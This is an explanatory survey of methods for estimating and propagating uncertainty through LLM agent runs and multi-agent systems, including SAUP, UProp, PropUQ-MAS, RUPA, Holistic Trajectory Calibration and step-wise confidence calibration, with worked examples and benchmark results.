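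The main drawback is that nobody can observe this kind of success while the system is running, because it depends on whether any successful way to continue exists. It may not be very informative either, because a perfect reviewer could repair almost any mistake as long as the filing is available. Nearly every stage would then count as a success until the report went out.

It can also be hard to judge whether each stage did its own job correctly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that long tasks often have many valid solutions, so several actions may be correct at the same step. It therefore has the agent estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole run will succeed given what has happened so far. The final outcome is the label for every step, and the scores don't need to be multiplied because each one already refers to the whole run.

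## How can uncertainty be computed across a whole run?

Multiplying the stages' confidence scores fails when their errors depend on each other, and a product of probabilities can't show how far off a numerical result might be. Statisticians have long used a formula for small numerical errors, or repeated sampling, to carry uncertainty through a calculation. Neither method suits a chain of LLMs well, so researchers have proposed several rules designed for agents.

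### The variance formula

Suppose the analyst in the accounts example computes a result *f* from two figures, *A* and *B*. The variance of a figure is the square of its standard deviation, which measures its typical error. To a first approximation:

var(*f*) ≈ *a*² var(*A*) + *b*² var(*B*) + 2*ab* cov(*A*, *B*)

Here *a* is how much *f* changes per unit change in *A* (the partial derivative), and *b* is the corresponding rate for *B*. The covariance, cov(*A*, *B*), is the correlation between the two errors multiplied by their standard deviations.

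Suppose the cost was $63.1 billion this year and $65.7 billion last year, and each figure has a standard deviation of $1 billion. The growth rate is 63.1/65.7 − 1 = −4.0%. It rises by 0.0152 for each extra $1 billion in this year's cost and falls by 0.0146 for each extra $1 billion in last year's. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the growth rate is √(0.0152² + 0.0146²) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

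If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the extractor left the same item out of both years, the covariance term is negative and the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. Errors in the same direction mostly cancel in a ratio. They add up in a sum, so the same correlation would raise the standard deviation of the two-year total from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion.

The formula treats *f* as a straight line near the measured values, so it is reliable only when errors are small. It also reduces all uncertainty to a single standard deviation, which poorly describes an extractor that gives several rows similar probabilities. In the earlier near-tie, the candidates were $71.2 billion, $63.1 billion and $60.5 billion, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Their average is $65.2 billion and their standard deviation is $4.6 billion, so the formula gives a growth rate of −0.7%,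 plus or minus 7 percentage points. The three candidates imply growth of 8.4%, −4.0% and −7.9%, none of which is close to −0.7%.

The formula can't be applied to free text, because a paragraph has no derivative with respect to the sentence it was based on. Adding the word "not" can reverse a conclusion, while many other changes may leave it intact.

### Passing on samples

Sampling needs no derivatives. Each stage draws an output at random, according to its probabilities, and passes it to the next. The spread of the final results over many runs estimates the uncertainty. With the near-tie above, about 36 of 100 reports would describe a rise in costs and 64 a fall. Sampling also accounts for dependence, because two stages that use the same sampled figure are right or wrong together in each run.

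In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) applied this to language pipelines, which usually passed on only the best analysis at each stage. A wrong parse of a sentence therefore carried over into every later stage. They instead sampled whole analyses and combined the results at the end. This improved performance on both tasks they tried: labelling who did what to whom in a sentence and deciding whether one text implies another.

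Self-driving cars use a similar pipeline. A detector finds the road users in each frame, a tracker links the detections into paths, and a forecaster predicts where each road user will go. If two pedestrians cross, the tracker may swap them, and the forecaster then predicts from a path that neither pedestrian took. *StreamMOTP* (2024) describes one remedy, a method called MTP by Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone, which links the detections in several ways and gives the forecaster the resulting sets of tracks.

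*Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) removes the handoff by forecasting directly from the detections, and its motion encoding includes the uncertainty about which detections belong to the same object. A survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), also covers systems that pass on the detector's internal features, similar to the proposal to pass on an LLM's activations.

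The number of model calls required limits sampling in systems of LLMs. Ten runs of a four-stage pipeline take 40 calls instead of four, and they give only a rough estimate. If the true share of reports describing a fall is 64%, ten runs estimate it with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and 100 runs with a standard error of 5 points. Keeping every branch takes far more calls, since ten candidates at each of four stages lead to 10,000 final outputs. Some runs can't be repeated at all because they have real effects, such as booking a flight. Like semantic entropy, sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time.

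### Separating the agent's doubt from everyone else's

Before choosing a cheaper rule, it helps to know what the total should contain. Oh and colleagues describe a run as an alternation of actions, which the agent chooses, and observations, which come back from tools, databases or the user. Their general formula is:

uncertainty of the run = uncertainty of the task and request + sum over all turns of (uncertainty of the action + uncertainty of the observation)

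Each term in the formula is conditional on everything before it. If uncertainty means entropy, the formula is exact, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its conditional probabilities. Methods for single answers keep only one action term, while methods for step-by-step reasoning keep the action terms but leave out the observation terms.

The separate terms are more useful than the total. Suppose a customer wants to fly on one of two dates, and the agent considers them equally likely. If the agent picks one at random, its action contributes one bit of entropy. If it asks, the customer's reply contributes one bit and the booking contributes none. The total is one bit in both cases, even though the guess is wrong half the time, but the action terms alone would differ. Oh and colleagues require a good measure to be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones,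 and the total doesn't meet that requirement here.

Entropy also includes uncertainty about harmless choices. An agent that is equally likely to open the index or search the filing, when either would work, has one bit of entropy but no added risk of error. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, because high entropy at one step may mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work.

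It is also unclear how to estimate the observation terms, since an agent's model cannot reliably predict what a user or a database will return. In their τ²-bench tests, Oh and colleagues averaged only the action terms. On the telecom tasks, this average even dropped more steeply towards the end in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Weighting each step by the agent's situation

An average treats a doubtful step on a sound path the same as a doubtful step after the agent has lost its way. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, which appeared at a 2025 conference as *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, give each step a weight for its situation:

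*U* = √[((*W*₁*U*₁)² + (*W*₂*U*₂)² + … + (*W*ₙ*U*ₙ)²) / *n*]

*U*ₖ is the uncertainty of step *k*, computed from its word probabilities and adjusted for length, and *W*ₖ is the step's weight. Squaring makes one very doubtful step count for more than several mildly doubtful ones. With uncertainties of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 and equal weights of 1, the result is 0.28. If the first step gets a weight of 2 because the agent was off course there, the result is 0.49. This score is for ranking runs and is not a probability of failure.

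The weight comes from two distances between texts, which a smaller language model estimates. The first is the distance between the question and what the agent has done so far. The second compares the agent's latest thought and action with what the search returned. The simplest version adds the two distances. The main version uses them in a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of visible measurements, to judge whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. To train this model, people have to label example steps with these three states.

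Zhao and colleagues used HotpotQA, MMLU and StrategyQA to test agents that search Wikipedia or Google. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions with unstated intermediate steps. The table shows AUROC for two of the three models. "Unweighted" is the same formula with every weight set to 1.

| Questions | Model | Best single-step score | Unweighted | SAUP |
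|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

Including the earlier steps helped in every row, though sometimes very little. The weights helped a lot on StrategyQA, a little on MMLU, and not at all on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, where all three plain averages Zhao and colleagues tried did slightly better than SAUP. Training on labelled examples didn't always help either. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, the simple sum of distances scored 0.809 and the trained version scored 0.783.

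### Adding what a step inherits

SAUP combines the steps' uncertainties but doesn't estimate how much doubt one step takes over from another. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measure this with mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

mutual information between *X* and *Y* = entropy of *Y* − entropy of *Y* once *X* is known

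Let *X* be the extractor's figure and *Y* the analyst's growth rate. In the near-tie, the three possible growth rates have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Once the figure is known, the division has only one answer, so the entropy is zero. The mutual information is therefore 1.58 bits, and all of the uncertainty about the growth rate comes from the figure. If the analyst ignored the figure and always wrote "costs were stable", the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information measures only dependence, so it can be high even when the earlier step was right.

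Rearranged, the definition gives the uncertainty of any step:

total uncertainty of a step = its own uncertainty, given the earlier decisions + mutual information with the earlier decisions

Duan and colleagues add this up over the steps of a run and adjust for the number of steps. The sum counts uncertainty more than once when later steps inherit it from earlier ones. In the example, the extractor and the analyst each contribute 1.58 bits, for a total of 3.16. The entropy of the two steps together is only 1.58 bits, because the extractor's choice determines the analyst's. Duan and colleagues state that their sum converges to the entropy of the whole run, but it converges to the larger figure unless the steps are independent. The sum may still work as a ranking score, since it gives extra weight to early uncertainty that affects many later steps.

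UProp estimates the mutual information by sampling, because computing it exactly would mean exploring every possible path. It runs the task ten times, generates ten candidate decisions at every step, and continues each run with one of the ten. A five-step task therefore takes about 500 generated decisions instead of five. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same decisions always produce the same observations. Under this assumption, the observation terms in Oh and colleagues' formula are zero.

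As a further shortcut, Duan and colleagues estimate how the current step would have varied under other earlier decisions by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. The current step then cancels out of UProp's formula, and the result depends only on how much the candidates at the earlier steps differed from the chosen ones. An analyst that ignored the extractor's figure would still get a large inherited uncertainty if the extractor's candidate figures had differed greatly from the chosen one. The measure of difference is also crude because it compares the text of the decisions character by character, so "$63.1 billion" and "$68.1 billion" count as almost the same.

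Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on tasks in a Linux operating system and on StrategyQA. UProp's average AUROC was 0.771 on the Linux tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA. The best competing method, which averaged the ordinary entropy of each step, reached 0.748 and 0.593. It scored higher than UProp in two of the ten comparisons.

Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's average on the Linux tasks by about five points, to 0.718. A plain average of entropies scored 0.748 on the same tasks, well above this reduced version, so UProp's two-point gain over the plain average is a better estimate of what the inherited part adds. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total in later steps. This is at least partly built in, because a later step has more earlier steps to inherit from.

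### Computing risk over a graph of messages

Both methods assume a single agent that works through a sequence of steps. In February 2026, Oh and colleagues noted that nobody had designed such a method for several agents. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later proposed one that treats the run as a graph. Every output is a node, and an arrow leads from each output to the later outputs that used it. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, each new output gets its own node, so the arrows never form a loop.

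An output is wrong, in this model, if the agent makes a mistake of its own or accepts a wrong message. The chance of this is:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × ∏(1 − α*r*ₚ)

In this rule, *u* is the agent's local uncertainty, *r*ₚ is the risk that a message it received is wrong, and α is the chance that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. The symbol ∏ means multiplying over all the messages. Here is the rule applied to the chain from the accounts example.

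| Agent | Local uncertainty *u* | Acceptance α | Calculation | Risk *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 0.20 | (no message) | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Analyst | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.200) | 0.262 |
| Writer | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.262) | 0.174 |

The risk rises at the analyst and falls at the writer, which would reject half of the analyst's errors. Unlike a plain product of confidences, the rule accounts for later agents repairing earlier errors. It needs only one pass through the graph, and a system can update the risk estimate while the agents are still working.

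But the drop to 0.174 optimistically assumes that an agent that rejects a wrong message is as accurate as one that received a correct message. In Nilayam and colleagues' debates, most of the changed answers were wrong. If 60% of the writer's replacements were wrong, its risk would be about 0.25.

### How well the rule works

Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents on school mathematics, medical exam questions and short programming tasks. They used three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B, all with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents worked in a chain, reported to a summariser, or exchanged messages freely. The local uncertainty came from either word probabilities or the agent's stated confidence.

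For the intermediate agents that exchanged messages freely, the rule raised AUROC by an average of 6.10% and rejection quality by 47.58%. Rejection quality, or the prediction rejection ratio, measures how quickly accuracy rises as outputs are discarded, starting with the most uncertain. It ranges from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for discarding every error first. For final answers in all three layouts, the median gains were 7.32% in AUROC and 41.36% in rejection quality.

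These gains are relative, so they sound larger than they are. A 6.1% gain raises an AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69. In one case, rejection quality rose 259%, from 0.056 to 0.201, which is still a weak score.

For the final answers, AUROC with the rule stayed below 0.7 in 43 of the 72 combinations of model, task, layout and local score. The best result was 0.854, on medical questions. On school mathematics, the rule raised the AUROC of stated confidence for the smallest model in a chain from 0.466 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

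AUROC fell in five of the 72 combinations:

| Model | Layout and task | Local score | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Summariser, mathematics | Word probabilities | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Summariser, mathematics | Word probabilities | 0.535 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chain, mathematics | Word probabilities | 0.715 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chain, programming | Word probabilities | 0.690 | 0.655 |
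| Qwen3-14B | Summariser, medicine | Stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.664 |

Three of the five drops occurred with the largest model. That is too few to establish a trend, but it is a reason to test the rule on stronger models before relying on it.

On medical questions with Qwen3-8B in a chain, the rule added 0.2 seconds per question and raised the AUROC of word probabilities from 0.754 to 0.842. UProp took 11.3 seconds on the same questions and reached an AUROC of 0.650.

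AUROC and rejection quality don't measure whether outputs with a computed risk of 0.174 are wrong about 17% of the time. A team that wants to use the computed risks as probabilities would have to check them against the outcomes of its own runs.

### Relying on agents to report what they accepted

The rule uses α, the probability that an agent accepts a wrong message. Nobody knows during a run which messages are wrong, so Liu and colleagues use the agent's own rating in place of α. After writing its output, the agent scores each message from 0 to 1 for how much it relied on it.

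They checked the scores on messages that were wrong. Agents repeated the sender's error 5% of the time when they reported the least reliance and 97% of the time when they reported the most. This is strong evidence that the reports are informative. But the check used the layout in which every agent writes a complete answer to the same question, so an agent could compare its answer with the sender's. It is harder for a writer to say how much one growth rate influenced a paragraph. An agent also can't report an influence that it doesn't notice.

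The reports had little effect on the results. In tests with Qwen3-8B and stated confidence, Liu and colleagues set every acceptance score to 1, as if agents believed everything they read. AUROC fell by no more than 0.015 in eight of nine settings and by 0.044 in the other.

In a simple chain, setting every α to 1 turns the rule into the product of the agents' confidences. On medical questions, the AUROC was 0.600 for the last agent's stated confidence alone, 0.785 for the product, and 0.791 for the full rule, so most of the gain came from including the earlier agents' confidences. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks runs, so a product can score fairly well even if it is badly wrong as a probability.

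### When two messages share a source

The rule also assumes that the messages an agent receives go wrong independently. Suppose an extractor's claim has a 0.2 risk of error. Two agents copy it without making mistakes, and a fourth agent merges the copies, also without mistakes. Each copy has a risk of 0.2, so the rule gives the merged result a risk of:

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36

The true risk is 0.2, because the copies are either both right or both wrong. With five copies, the rule would give 0.67. The rule can also rank reports in the wrong order. A report built on two copies of this claim would look riskier than a report built on a single source whose risk is 0.3.

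Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumptions may fail, for instance when several messages together mislead an agent. But shared sources are fairly common. In their own free-exchange layout, later agents read both earlier messages and answers that already used them.

The rule also ignores whether the agents agree. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four painters work 3/8 of every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each of them worked. One agent correctly answered 189, while two others wrongly divided by four and got 47.25. The summariser chose 47.25, with a local uncertainty of only 0.10. The rule raised the risk to 0.47, which was a useful warning, but it used only the agents' uncertainties and the acceptance scores. Three identical answers with the same uncertainties and scores would also have produced 0.47.

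### Linking distant steps

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao et al., 2026) also uses a graph, but its links connect steps within one agent's run. Its method, RUPA, links the current step to the previous step and to the latest message from the user or environment. It also looks for earlier steps that the current one repeats, continues, offers an alternative to, or responds to after a failure. Separately, it compares the current step with the original task to check how far the step has strayed.

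RUPA gives tools and users their own uncertainty, as Oh and colleagues' formula requires. For the agent's steps, this comes from word probabilities. For the environment, it comes from visible signs of trouble, such as a failed command, an empty result or conflicting feedback. The score of the current step is then:

*R* = *U* + 0.7*G* + 0.3*m*

*U* is the step's own uncertainty and *m* is an average of all earlier scores that favours recent ones. *G* is the part that arrives through the links:

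*G* = Σ *w*(*P* + *Q*) / Σ *w*

*P* is the score stored at a linked step, *Q* is the distance from the original task, and *w* is the weight of the link. The weight depends on the type of relation and shrinks by a fifth with each additional step back. Preset strengths range from 0.95 for repetition to 0.35 for one step simply following another.

By default, RUPA looks for links only within the last five steps, so an older error can affect the current score only through the scores of the steps in between or through *m*. RUPA also adds each step's own uncertainty to an average of earlier scores. As the formulas stand, scores therefore climb during a run even if every step is equally uncertain, and they can't serve as probabilities.

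The strong weight on repetition is also debatable. Ma and colleagues found that the most suspicious steps in failed runs were highly repetitive. But repetition is common in successful runs too, as the earlier comparison using Gemini 3 Flash showed.

Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight models on τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, from 0.577 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 for Gemma 4 31B. It beat the next-best method, which varied by model, by 0.01 to 0.05. It lost some individual comparisons, most clearly on τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, where it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716. On Terminal-Bench 2, predictions of the same model's failures were no better than chance.

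The links themselves seem to help. For the model MiniMax-M2.7, AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.678 without the graph and to 0.681 when the links were random. RUPA could also distinguish failed GAIA runs from successful ones when their word probabilities indicated almost equal confidence. In that group, its AUROC was about 0.85, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary entropy.

Agents can also use the scores to choose actions. When Ma and colleagues had agents generate several possible actions at each step and take the one with the lowest score, Qwen3.5-27B completed 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. It completed 10.5% when it picked at random and 15.0% with SAUP's scores, the best alternative.

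*G* is an average, so two copies of one claim don't inflate it. But an average gives the wrong result in some cases that PropUQ-MAS's rule handles correctly. One example, ignoring RUPA's other terms, is a faultless agent that accepts two messages, each with a 0.2 risk of error.

| What the two messages are | True risk | PropUQ-MAS's rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one claim | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
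| Independent facts, both needed | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Independent answers to one question that agree | At most 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

In the last row, both answers are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Even if wrong answers always agreed with each other, the risk of error when the two answers agree would be 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06.

The two risks are the same in all three rows, so no fixed rule that uses only them can be right in every row. The calculation also has to account for whether the messages come from the same source and whether the result requires both of them or only one. Sampling whole runs handles shared sources without this information, but it takes many times as much compute. Recording the origin of each claim as it moves through the system takes less.

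## Can a system predict its own failure while it is still running?

A team can apply propagation rules only if it knows which steps depend on one another, and few systems record this. It can instead save its finished runs, mark which ones succeeded, and train a predictor on them to recognise runs that are likely to fail. The predictor doesn't need to model how any particular error spreads.

### Learning from finished runs

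*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes a method of this kind called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC computes 48 features from the probability that the agent's model gave to each token it wrote during a run. Of these, 19 describe how confidence changes from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how much confidence varies within a step, and 5 describe the number of steps and their length. Logistic regression, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, then turns the features into a probability that the run succeeded.

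The model is simple because labelled runs are scarce. Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 per benchmark, and neural networks trained on 100 to 400 of them were less accurate and much less stable. A reduced version of HTC also drops the features that add little.

The eight benchmarks cover factual questions, mathematics, science and general assistance. The table shows the reduced version's results on three of them: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard expert questions). "Rescaled" means that a single number, fitted to past outcomes, adjusts all token confidences.

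| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, rescaled token confidence | ECE, HTC | AUROC, best simple score | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.433 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On HLE, HTC greatly reduces calibration error (ECE) but barely improves ranking. It evidently learned that the agent seldom succeeds on HLE, which corrects the probabilities but hardly helps identify the few tasks where the agent does succeed. Across all eight benchmarks, HTC's AUROC, which measures ranking, ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

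The same difference appears when HTC is used on a new task. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of the MMLU exam questions, ranked HLE runs as well as a version trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, probably because the agent succeeds far more often on MMLU-Pro. The probabilities did carry over between similar tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 from training on HotpotQA directly. But the SimpleQA version ranked GPQA runs less well than a version trained on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

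Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. It had a better ECE than the version trained on GAIA's own runs (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

These results are for finished runs. HTC uses the last step and the total number of steps, which are unknown until the run ends. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the features on unfinished runs as well. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to label each step by its type of action, such as searching or calculating, and to measure how early in a run patterns in confidence can predict failure.

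### Checking the forecast at every step

A running agent can state its chance of success at each step. Lin and colleagues tested whether these forecasts are reliable. They treat each step as a checkpoint, pair the chance stated there with the run's final outcome, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the pairs. They call this measure trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE). A run with six steps contributes six pairs, all with the same outcome.

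In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. The TC-ECE was 0.125. Averaged over all checkpoints, stated confidence exceeded the success rate by only about one percentage point, but the results for individual steps were very different.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance of success | Share that succeeded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
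| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end, and the two errors cancel in the average. Its confidence fell after step 3, but most of the successful runs had finished by then, and the success rate among the remaining runs fell even faster.

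The evidence for this drift is that the signed gaps rose by 38 points from early to late steps. They rose in all 5,000 random resamplings of the runs. The size of the worst step's error is not evidence of drift. The worst step that had enough data had an ECE of 0.289, 2.3 times the TC-ECE, but small groups produce large gaps by chance, and ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so the worst of several small groups nearly always looks bad. Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same number of runs at each. Its worst step typically had 2.2 times its overall error, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

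Recalibration can hide the problem. A correction fitted to all checkpoints at once reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the gap at step 6 grew from 32 to 41 points.

A stronger model was also overconfident late in its runs. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often (72% against 66%), but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.248, about twice the weaker model's. It was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early in its runs and 61 points late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

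Lin and colleagues then tested the models on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by 42 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 83. But their confidence in single actions was too low on average, both early and late. Checking one kind of stated confidence therefore reveals little about the other.

### A baseline that only counts steps

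Lin and colleagues tested whether stated confidence adds anything by comparing it with a baseline that uses only the step number. The baseline estimates from past runs how often an agent that reaches a given step goes on to succeed.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
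| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference is clear after allowing for the number of comparisons. Gemini's runs on the same questions were so short and uniform that the step number was useless for ranking them (0.495). Gemini's stated confidence ranked them better but was much worse calibrated than the baseline. On ALFWorld, the step number did much better on both measures, because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the step limit.

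Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. Pooling checkpoints from different steps probably explains part of this, because Llama's confidence rose during its runs and most of the late checkpoints belong to runs that failed. The AUROC therefore often compares Llama's high confidence late in a failing run with its lower confidence early in a successful one. The forecasts may be less misleading among runs that have reached the same step.

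Run length can also make a score look better than it is. Multiplying Qwen's stated confidence in each action gave an AUROC of 0.732 on ALFWorld, about as good as the step number. But this product falls with every step, so it partly measures the number of steps. Adding the total length of a run to the baseline raised the AUROC for Llama by another 0.22, because a run that uses all 50 steps has almost certainly failed. A monitor can't use the total length, since it is known only when the run ends.

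HTC may benefit from the same hindsight. On runs pooled from seven benchmarks, its five features for run and step length reached an AUROC of 0.783 on their own, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling inflates both figures, because a predictor can score well just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The pooled score of 0.843 is higher than HTC's score on any single benchmark.

### Training an agent to forecast its own result

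Agents might forecast better if their training rewarded accurate forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The agent attempts each training task six times, and at every step it earns a reward for its forecast of the final outcome:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated chance of success, and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The subtracted term is the squared error from the Brier score. The expected reward is highest when the agent states the true probability.

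The study tested four variants of this reward on ALFWorld. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that improvement came from a general drop in confidence, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. This was closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only about 6%. That share is lower than the task completion rate because successful attempts are much shorter than failed ones.

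A forecast can rank steps correctly because some tasks are easier, because some attempts are going better, or because of how far the run has progressed. The study separates these effects. Over all steps, the step number alone ranked steps by their chance of success better than any trained agent did. But the step number was no better than guessing over the first three steps, so something else must explain the improvement there.

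That cause was the difficulty of the task. Training taught the agent which tasks it would fail, but did not clearly improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. For successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. The trained agent could judge which tasks it would fail as early as the first step, before the environment had responded. In a small test with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent had given an estimate of exactly 50% at that step on all 64 tasks.

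TextWorld, a set of text-based games, is a partial exception, because training improved the comparison between attempts by 0.07 over the first three steps. But the trained agent's average AUROC was only about 0.51, and an agent rewarded only for completing tasks and using the right format did equally well.

Signals that require no training can also compete with a trained forecast. On recorded ALFWorld runs, training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.517 to 0.681, but the untrained model's token entropy already had an AUROC of 0.741. On recorded runs from WebShop, the shopping benchmark, the trained forecast did better (0.850 against 0.806), though only about 20 of the steps came from successful runs.

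### When uncertainty rises during a run

How a model's confidence changes from step to step may matter more than its confidence at any single step. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, studied this by having Qwen2.5-7B solve 300 school math problems step by step, without tools. After each step, Zhao had the model finish the solution five times and computed the entropy of the five answers.

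If the entropy never rose from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% otherwise. Accuracy was 50.8% with one rise and 28.6% with two or more. Neither the size of the rises nor the total fall in entropy predicted success. Entropy can also fall a lot when a model quickly becomes certain of a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between answers with no rise and the rest was 33 points on harder mathematics problems and 35 points with a Mistral model, but only 5 to 14 points when Zhao repeated the original experiment with other random seeds.

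Here too, solution length is a strong predictor of success. A longer solution has more chances for entropy to rise, and ranking solutions from shortest to longest worked as well as the entropy pattern over the full range of thresholds. At the threshold Zhao emphasises, where the system answers 74% of the questions, the entropy pattern gave 68.8% accuracy and length gave 65.6%. The pattern still predicted success after a statistical adjustment for length, so it does seem to add information that length doesn't provide. But generating three complete solutions and measuring their agreement gave 70.6% at the same threshold, with little more than half as much text as the entropy method.

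Zhao also found that confidence based on token probabilities became less well calibrated as the reasoning went on, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The evidence for this trend is weaker than those two figures suggest. Zhao describes the rise as steady, but the reported rank correlation is 0.27 (*p* = 0.45), and a steady rise would give 1. At the first step, all the confidence values were between 0.80 and 0.82, so the ECE there is mostly the gap between 81% confidence and 63% accuracy. Average confidence hardly changed at later steps, so ECE probably increased because the problems that need eight steps are harder, as with the HotpotQA runs still going at step 6.

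### What a useful predictor has to add

A team needs relatively few outcomes from its own tasks to calibrate forecasts well. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve on the agent's raw forecasts in about three quarters of trials, and 200 were enough almost every time. More labels did not improve the ranking. For Llama on ALFWorld, the correction reduced the TC-ECE to almost zero by giving nearly every checkpoint the same 11% chance.

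The predictors that rank runs more accurately use evidence about how the run is going. HTC combines many such signals, and Zhao's method tests whether the likely answer is becoming clearer. An untrained agent's stated confidence has no comparable record of success, and training the agent on outcomes mainly taught it which tasks are hard. This helps decide whether to start a task, but a monitor must also detect when a task the agent can usually do is going wrong.

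The fairest test for a monitor compares attempts at the same task that have reached the same step. On this test, none of the trained ALFWorld agents clearly improved on the untrained one. HTC and Zhao's method might do better, but their published comparisons don't control for both the task and the step.

### Why a late warning is worth less

ALFWorld also shows when errors happen, because its planner can compute how many actions remain to the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it made the remaining plan longer. In runs with at least one error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action.

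The agents undid the damage in about 60% of these runs, in that the remaining plan later returned to the length it had before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. The reported figures imply that about 78% and 71% of their error-free runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to agents using so many steps on repairs that too few remain to finish the task. Difficulty probably contributes too, since harder games cause both more errors and more failures.

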